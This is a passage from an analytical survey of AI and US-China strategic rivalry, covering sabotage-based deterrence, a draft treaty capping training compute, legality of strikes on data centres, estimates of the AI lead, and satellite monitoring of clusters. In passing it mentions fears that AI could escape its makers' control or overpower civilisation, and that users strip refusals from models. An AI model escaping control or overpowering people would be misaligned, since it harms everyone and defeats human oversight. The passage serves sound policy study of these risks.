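Nobody can yet give a complete guarantee of this kind. Users often get models to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing. A rival would need to confirm that the AI systems it knew about obeyed the rules and that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Making the guarantee permanent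 might leave the developers unable to correct a mistake.

Patell and Guest also consider limits on the weapons themselves. An "active shield" would fire only after an attack, but both sides would have reason to learn how to fool it. A weapon that disabled itself outside a certain area would be simpler, because it would only need to track its own location.

Congress could act sooner by tightening its oversight of first strikes and covert action. But Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince rivals that such weapons are close.

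### What Washington and Beijing have said

Mueller wants the two governments to discuss shared risks and beneficial uses of AI, which might make the status quo at least slightly more acceptable to both. They can build on a small achievement from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The public record for 2025 is less encouraging. At a summit in Paris in February, China signed an international declaration on AI and the United States refused to. In July the Trump administration published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race". Three days later, in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. In 2026 the two governments quarrelled in public over distillation, though by September they were planning another meeting between their leaders.

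None of these statements from 2024 and 2025 addressed the fear that one country might use AI to dominate the other. Patell and Guest call private assurances "cheap talk" because an insincere government can give them as easily as a sincere one. They still think regular meetings are useful, because each side can learn whether the other believes its assurances and can renew them after a change of government.

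### Promises made before dominance

The obvious objection is that a state's promises will not bind it once it is dominant, because it could then ignore its allies, recover its chips and retrain its models. Patell and Guest largely accept this for ordinary promises. They think material penalties and technical limits might do better, but concede that these too would struggle if the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it.

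Their main reply is that a real government would seldom be so certain. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to dominate others. It might also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case the promise only has to last until then. This is a good answer while the doubts are large, as they are now, but they may shrink as AI improves. Restraint would then become less convincing when it was most needed.

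RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a game-theoretic study published in 2026, finds a similar problem in agreements between rivals. In the model, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, until AGI arrives, it repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat. As AGI approaches, less time remains to punish cheating, and the game comes to resemble the single-round one in which Root found that mutual sabotage dominates. At that point, only penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives might deter cheating.

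An escrow of chips is meant to be such a penalty, but the United States would have to set it up early, when few officials would think it necessary. By the time its rivals were frightened enough to make the sacrifice seem worthwhile, they might be too sure of the danger for the escrow to change their minds.

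## The view that force should only back an international agreement

An escrow of chips would restrain one country, but other writers want every country to accept the same limits on AI development. They would allow force only against countries that break those limits. They expect this to deter better than MAIM, because each government would know in advance what would provoke an attack and how to avoid one.

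A published limit that binds everyone would also make an attack look less like a bid for power, because the attacker would have given up the same technology. And it would give the leader something in return for halting.

In the earlier comparison of racing and halting, superintelligence is worth 10 to the leader and sabotage works half the time, so racing is worth 5 minus half the extra harm sabotage does. If halting is worth nothing, the leader halts only if that harm is more than 10. But if halting is worth 5, because rivals halt too and everyone keeps the AI they already have, any extra harm makes halting the better choice.

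### From an airstrike to a draft agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known version of this proposal. He thinks superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing allowed for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

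The article didn't explain who would order the strike or what they would try first. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposal might cause. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky put diplomacy first and ruled out nuclear weapons. He argues that if North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, the United States and China should tell it that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but would accept the risk. He also thinks blunt warnings prevent wars, and cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite warnings as weakness.

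*Refining MAIM*, which David Abecassis wrote for MIRI in April 2025 but in his own name, is about when states should intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues would have them act when AI systems begin doing AI research by themselves, which Abecassis considers far too late. He also finds their argument circular, because they expect the threat of sabotage to win a state the right to inspect its rival's projects, but the state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

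He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would prevent advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits. The essay is a sketch, and he does not say who would judge a breach or what steps must come before force.

The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It has fifteen articles with commentary, and its main limits are on the number of calculations (FLOP) used in training.

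| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run above 10²² FLOP but within the bans | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) | Must be in a monitored facility |
| Research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Restricted or banned |

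The draft sets a strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach that limit, so small unmonitored clusters are not much of a threat, but Colossus 2 could reach it in under an hour. Passing the limit once would not produce superintelligence, but a government that expelled the inspectors from such a site could make a lot of progress toward it before anyone responded. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. Destroying the chips and the factories might give the world a decade's warning, but they chose to keep existing AI in use because they thought governments were more likely to accept that.

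### Who would decide, and what comes before force

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips and inspect sites. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council confirmed a breach, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes.

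Except in emergencies, members must try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking a Protective Action. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

A member with "credible evidence" of a breach may attack without the Council's permission. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and because it works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. If one of them accused the other, the Council would probably deadlock and the accuser would have to decide alone whether to use force. The procedure could work well against a small state, but it leaves the United States and China in a standoff much like MAIM, with clearer limits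 and more inspections.

### A world of sabotage or an agreed halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare an agreed halt with a world in which states slow each other's AI by threatening sabotage. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low under the halt, but as high and medium under threats of sabotage. Such threats keep the peace only while each side can see the other's projects, can disrupt them, and has time to act before a secret project succeeds. Even if the states stopped fearing each other, they might still build dangerous AI for profit.

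These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and the low risk of war applies to a halt that is already working. Setting one up could be more dangerous, especially if it meant forcing a reluctant nuclear power to join. They also see a path from the standoff to a halt. States that opened their projects to monitoring and dismantled some of their data centres would make the standoff safer and end up with something close to a halt.

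Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues supports part of this view without asking for a halt. He wants every country to adopt strict safety and security standards that others can verify. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. His argument suggests that, without agreed standards, a frightened government that attacks is acting on its own guess about how dangerous a project is, and the victim can fairly say that it broke no rule. If standards were in place, the attacker would be responding to a breach that other governments could check and that the owner had had a chance to correct.

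In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe doubt that traditional arms control suits AI, because civilian and military AI are often identical and inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. The MIRI draft partly avoids their objection by limiting all large-scale training, civilian or military. Its inspectors would still see training code and data, which neither government would readily show the other.

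Scher and colleagues admit there is little sign that either government wants a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then warn each other of major training runs and only later negotiate limits they could verify.

### What other states could do

Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a halt by the United States and China alone would not last either, because another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two to bring nearly every other country into an agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by threatening sanctions. Only members could own or run the chips and factories that need supervision.

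Under the draft, these other members could make complaints, request inspections and propose amendments, but the Council could turn down their requests and proposals. It might offer seats to states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands has such leverage because TSMC's factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, as MIRI notes. South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so the draft would copy Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

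Any one of these suppliers would lose sales and anger a much stronger country if it acted alone. Together, they could refuse to supply new chips and machines unless both leaders accepted inspections. A military threat would be much less believable. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but few people would expect either to bomb an American or Chinese data centre. They would be more useful as mediators and inspectors, and for their votes on the Security Council.

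This leverage will probably shrink. Withholding machines, like export controls, would not affect chips already installed. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, five years from now 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today. A leader with very capable AI might also learn to make the parts it now imports. Middle powers would therefore do best to bargain now, while the leaders still need their suppliers.

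### What the law allows

Yudkowsky calls the force he has in mind lawful because states would announce the rules and anyone could avoid an attack by obeying them. International law sets a different test. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The main exceptions are self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", under Article 51, and action authorised by the Security Council.

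The MIRI draft relies on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence could be so dangerous, and arrive so fast, that states must act in self-defence before an attack occurs. This argument is weak under current law. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may appear later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, the legal site Just Security reported a broad consensus among international lawyers that the operation went beyond self-defence, because neither country had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one.

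AI fits Article 51 even less well. If the fear is that a model will escape its makers' control, the state training it may not intend to attack anyone.

The Security Council can authorise force against any "threat to the peace", without waiting for an armed attack, and could decide that an unsupervised AI project was such a threat. But it needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Each of these permanent members can veto action against itself, so the Council could authorise a strike on a small state that none of them protected, but not on American or Chinese data centres.

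An agreement could add some legal authority, because members could consent in advance to action on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But a government facing an attack would probably withdraw its consent, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that never signed it. The MIRI draft nevertheless allows attacks on non-members, including states that have left, so its legal basis is weakest against the non-members its supporters worry about most.

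A state might attack even if doing so were illegal, as the bombing of Iran shows. But illegality would weaken the attacker's claim to be enforcing a common rule and leave the victim's allies freer to retaliate.

### The danger of a pretext

A state that wanted to attack a rival for other reasons could use an enforcement clause as its excuse. A forum commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said it would be incendiary for a treaty to approve the use of force in advance, and pointed out that no similar agreement exists for nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs, but the treaty gave nobody the right to attack them.

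Iraq is the most troubling precedent. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of 1998, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors, as a model for their clause. Five years later the same two governments used Iraq's alleged breaches of its disarmament obligations to justify invading the country. UN inspectors were still at work there and had asked for more time. The stockpiles of banned weapons turned out not to exist.

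Scher and colleagues reply that frightened states will use force whether or not an agreement allows it, so it is better for the agreement to specify when they may use it and when they must stop. The ban on regime change would have ruled out the invasion of Iraq, and other members could complain of misuse. It is also harder to make false claims about a large cluster than about a hidden stockpile, because a cluster needs a building and a great deal of power.

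This is a reasonable answer for small states, but it does less to restrain the United States or China. Either could declare an emergency, skip the earlier steps and block the review, and the other members' promise not to retaliate would make the attack less risky. A stricter clause could allow force only after the accused state had refused an inspection. That would make a false accusation much easier to expose, but it would also give a state that really was cheating more time.

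## Would a lead in AI decide the balance of power?

Few governments would risk war with a nuclear power over a small disadvantage, so a state that attacked a rival's AI would do so largely out of fear that the rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A lead must be both large and lasting to be decisive. For example, a country that had by far the best weapon designs for six months might lose its lead before it could build many of the weapons.

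### The case for a decisive lead

The argument starts with the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two further stages. In a "technology explosion", AI speeds up research in other fields too. In an "industrial explosion", machines build the factories and robots that make more machines.

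There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, and thinks most of it is due to AI.

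Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Informal polls like these may well exaggerate, but the difference between 12 and 1.9 also suggests that research needs chips and experiments as well as people's time. METR nevertheless saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

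Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration of AI research compounds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as expecting the resulting systems to be able to "very quickly develop novel weapons and very easily overpower human civilization". Her fear is about what the AI would do, and it doesn't follow that the state that built it would gain anything.

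Others do expect the state to gain. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts hope AGI will give a state: military and cyber power that no other state can resist, defences that can stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Either of the first two could undo nuclear deterrence.

Faster economic growth from AI would shift the balance of power only gradually. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. The faster-growing economy is only 26% larger after one year, but about ten times as large after ten. Growth can make a state dominant only if its rivals fail to copy the technology for years.

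### Why nuclear weapons might still protect the loser

Fearon's chapter in the same collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, makes the most thorough case that a lead in AI would not be decisive. He first objects to arguments that assume a superintelligence could do anything physics allows. If it could, no defence against it would be possible, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build it would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Fearon therefore asks what *no* AI could do, however intelligent.

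Physics sets the loosest limit on what an AI can do, such as ruling out travel faster than light. Randomness is more useful to a defender. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, an AI cannot know the route before the order goes out. It could in principle predict the toss, but only with detailed measurements it has no way of getting.

Complexity also limits the advantage from a lead in AI. Whether a war will break out in a given year, or turn nuclear, depends on a vast number of small interactions that nobody can observe, and more intelligence does not supply the missing information. Large organisations pose a similar problem, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, budgets and thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

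The lack of test data matters most for a nuclear first strike. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse this against the real enemy. It could run simulations but would have no good way to tell whether they were right.

In a hypothetical attack on 200 weapons, an attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each one has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9% raises the overall chance to 82%, which still leaves an 18% risk that at least one survives. AI might well improve the odds for each weapon, but the attacker would be risking its cities without being able to measure beforehand whether those odds were 99% or 99.9%.

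Fearon then imagines an exchange of threats and responses. To stop AI from breaking into the computers that control its nuclear weapons, a country could disconnect them from outside networks. AI might instead brainwash or blackmail the people in charge. Fearon has no answer to this, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems. If AI perfected missile defence, the rival could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the defender's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon writes that it "would really be something" if AI could also catch every smuggler.

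The defender has plenty of other options. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put their missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

Fearon concludes that a nuclear state will remain very dangerous to invade, whoever gets AGI first. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure. The stronger side usually wins a conventional war, but Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one, and neither new weapons nor a much larger economy would change this.

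The argument is convincing for a state that has time to respond. But decoys, submarines and new ways of delivering bombs take years to build, and a sudden advance in AI could leave a state dangerously exposed until they were ready. Fearon accepts that AI might weaken a country's existing deterrent and that trying to restore it could itself be risky. He still thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

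Fearon's argument also allows for some losses to a rival with AGI. Such a rival might take or hold territory that the other state would not risk nuclear war over, and Fearon mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help. States without nuclear weapons would have no comparable protection of their own. He also takes no position on AI that acts on its own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should fear that a rival will lose control of a superintelligence, and a government's missiles would give it little reassurance against that danger.

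### Advantages on the battlefield

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that AGI could help an army make better and faster decisions in an ordinary war. He expects both advantages to be smaller than they sound.

Better decisions help less against an enemy that acts unpredictably on purpose. Even the most intelligent guesser can expect to predict a fair coin toss only half the time. Many famous victories were also gambles, and even the best gamble an AGI could find might fail. Germany conquered France in 1940 partly by misleading the Allies about where it would attack, but if French and British generals had realised this sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army.

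Speed matters more, since fast-reacting drone swarms might overwhelm defences that now stop human attackers. But armies adapt, and in Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that an army would need constant replacements, which means its factories would limit what its AI could achieve. Even a complete victory might not bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

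Weisiger thinks AGI would most clearly outperform people in cyberwar. But he points out that Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society with cyberattacks, even though it has every reason to use its best cyberweapons. That example is less reassuring than it was when he wrote in November 2025, because AI models have since broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Disconnecting nuclear command systems may still keep such models out, but power grids and military supply systems are harder to disconnect.

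Fearon agrees that a one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly strengthen a conventional attack for a while. If both sides could hack each other's systems, he thinks it might slightly favour peace, because neither could be confident that its own systems would work in a war.

### How far behind China is

How long an American lead would last depends first on how large it is now. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range: four to 14 months). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

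Rankings can give a very different impression of the gap between Chinese and American models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of scores on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in late November and the best American one 65. That is a gap of 28%. A percentage gap on one test is weak evidence of how long it would take to catch up, so the estimates in months are a better guide.

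Estimates of the US lead over China agree fairly well. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison of two recent models that found a gap of six to seven months, and reports that tighter controls on chips and distillation might widen it to nine. The lead also varies by task. In July Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% on hacking tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. By mid-September its general ranking had fallen to ninth, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

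All these figures compare models the public can use. Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models it had not released, so the real American lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good ones.

A lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, and American developers then double their pace for a year while the Chinese do not. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the Americans advance by 24 and the Chinese by 12, so the difference grows from seven to 19. But the lag rises only from seven months to nine and a half, because the Chinese models at the end of the year are as good as American models were nine and a half months earlier.

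### Forecasts, and how a lead could disappear

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

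They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their own model of AI progress, restricted to scenarios that match METR's findings, gives a median of February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model gave a chance below 4% of so much acceleration by November. Because METR's findings were so unlikely under the model, it is a weak basis for a date only three months away, and the group admits that it published in a hurry.

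The group has changed its dates before. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's findings seriously but does not accept the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Even so, the possibility is now close enough for a government to plan around.

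A sudden advance would not guarantee a lasting lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method behind it, and perhaps the weights. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI knowledge spreads even without theft. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept quiet about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

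Some technological leads last for decades. The West has kept its lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines that long because both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends partly on such factories and skills, and partly on ideas that are easy to share. A new training method may spread in months, but China would need much longer to copy the chips needed to use it at the same scale.

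Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI will gain a permanent lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power, and think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They wrote this six months before METR's assessment, but one year of faster progress does not show whether returns will diminish later.

They argue that AI competition has no finish line. A temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. The leader would have to do this before its rival caught up, and against a nuclear power it would face all the difficulties that Fearon describes. A lead of seven or even 14 months looks too short for that, unless AI speeds up building weapons as much as designing them.

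### What leaders believe

Even an illusory advantage could provoke an attack. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about when AGI will arrive and what it will do matter more for deterrence than the facts. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, or its widespread use in armies until more than a few years after that. But a president who had read the AI Futures Project's forecast might decide he had only months to act.

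A mistaken fear need not lead to an attack, though. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, and Soviet leaders took the threat to their deterrent seriously. They studied countermeasures and pressed for limits on the project, but did not attack it. The shield was many years away, which gave them time to learn that it was not working. Leaders who expected superintelligence within a year might not feel they had that time.

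In public, China's leaders say little about the danger that AGI would let the United States dominate them. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who focus on getting AI into every part of the economy under state control. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine" of a technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). But he put threats to Communist Party rule first among six risks. The others included foreign spying, restrictions on technology exports and the military use of AI, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), which drew on *Newsweek*.

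Some Chinese institutions do discuss a sudden leap in AI. In 2025 the cyberspace regulator warned that AI might advance unexpectedly and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Both warnings concern loss of control rather than American domination. In the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely and that the *Qiushi* article may not signal a change in policy. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

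Beijing seems to think the American lead is worth something. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a worldwide slowdown in September, an analyst at the research firm Omdia told *The Guardian* that China saw such calls as an attempt to lock in America's advantage, according to Enikos' *Κίνα*. This doesn't show that Beijing expects the lead to end in conquest, since a government can resent a purely economic disadvantage.

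American officials talk about winning much more openly. The administration's AI plan calls for "global dominance", and Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as quoted by Arbel and Tokson. Most of this is milder than it sounds. The plan says that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, which falls far short of being able to disarm China. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He evidently meant existing AI, since he said it was already bringing prosperity.

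American beliefs about the size of the lead do not follow the measurements closely either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they fear being overtaken regardless of benchmark results, and support that fear with selective evidence about China's electricity, data or engineers. A leading country this anxious could feel threatened by a rival that was still well behind.

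This is weak evidence of how either government would behave in a crisis, because it consists mainly of speeches, official publications and outsiders' impressions, some of them in translation. Trump said after meeting Xi in November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. If Xi believed that American AGI would make China's nuclear weapons useless, he would have good reason not to say so publicly.

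American talk of dominance could also help create that belief. Arbel and Tokson warn that when one country treats AI as a race, its rival sees the extra investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response, which seems to confirm that the race was real. An American official may mean only that American companies should sell the most AI, but officials in Beijing have to consider that he may mean something worse.

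## Could a rival see the danger in time?

Before it can sensibly attack, a government needs to know how far a rival's AI has advanced. The warning must come early enough to act on and be clear enough to justify the risk of war. Outsiders can find most of the large data centers where companies train AI, but they learn far less about the work inside.

### What outsiders can observe

Large data centres are conspicuous mainly because they need so much cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment at such a site looks out of place beside a fairly small building. In one test the paper cites, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital,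 and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

Power lines are another clue. Scher and colleagues point out that public satellite images already show the lines feeding aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power. Chip sales also leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

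They think hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but not impossible. Huawei's site at Horinger is a little smaller than that, so China could in principle have another like it that no outsider knows about. But a cluster of that size has only about 5% of the compute of Colossus 2, so its owner would need much better algorithms to win a race using it.

Outsiders cannot see improvements in algorithms, because a better training method needs no new building. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite images probably can't distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage adds that a country can use compute in another country's territory, and that outside signals are unlikely to show whether a cluster is doing civilian or military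 work. Unreleased models are even harder to judge. METR had to work inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and no foreign intelligence service will be given that access.

### Four problems with watching a rival

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks these blind spots could undermine MAIM. His August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers describes four problems, the first being that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was about to pull ahead. They might also miss a better algorithm, as many of them missed DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior policymakers in January 2025. R1 is an awkward example, though, because DeepSeek had released a preview of it two months earlier. Better satellites would not have helped, since the officials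 already had the evidence and didn't appreciate it.

Arnold's second problem is speed, because a breakthrough might be over before a rival's intelligence service understood it. If each side knows this, each may reason that the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and that it should attack first.

Third, development is spread over many organisations. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier AI, some at several sites. Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because American laboratories are badly protected and Chinese ones have close ties to a secretive state. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which anyone can examine.

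Fourth, watching a rival can itself raise tensions. A spy who can see how far a laboratory has got can probably also steal its methods, so the owner cannot tell whether the rival is spying to reassure itself or to copy the work. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create these problems. But the problems do more harm to a strategy that depends on noticing the right moment to act than to one that doesn't, such as making one's own country harder to attack. Their more practical answer is that MAIM would give states a reason to accept inspections and location checks on chips, which they would otherwise be slow to accept.

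### No obvious moment to attack

Even a government with excellent intelligence would have to choose when to act, because a laboratory could move gradually toward fully automated research, which is Hendrycks and Khoja's red line.

Suppose one state automates another 5% of its research every month, reaches 100% after 20 months, and gains a decisive advantage six months later. Its rival needs seven months to respond: three to hear about a change, two to confirm it and two to prepare an attack. If the rival waits for full automation, it attacks in month 27, a month too late. If it responds to 80% automation, it attacks in month 23, with three months to spare. But 80% is not obviously more threatening than 75%, and the rival's own laboratories may have automated just as much.

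The result depends on how long the last stage takes. If the advantage comes a year after full automation instead of six months, the late trigger leaves five months to spare. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They accept that the gap might be too short, and say that states could then agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Crossing those lines would be harder to detect from outside, so enforcing them would depend heavily on inspections.

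### Why most alarms could be false

A government that searches many sites for a rare danger will mostly flag harmless ones, even if its methods are good. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which was probably too low even then. Suppose there are 1,000, two of which house a dangerous project, and an intelligence service flags 90% of dangerous sites and 5% of harmless ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 dangerous sites and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 3.5% of the sites it flagged would be dangerous.

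It can do better by requiring several independent checks, each as accurate as the first, to agree.

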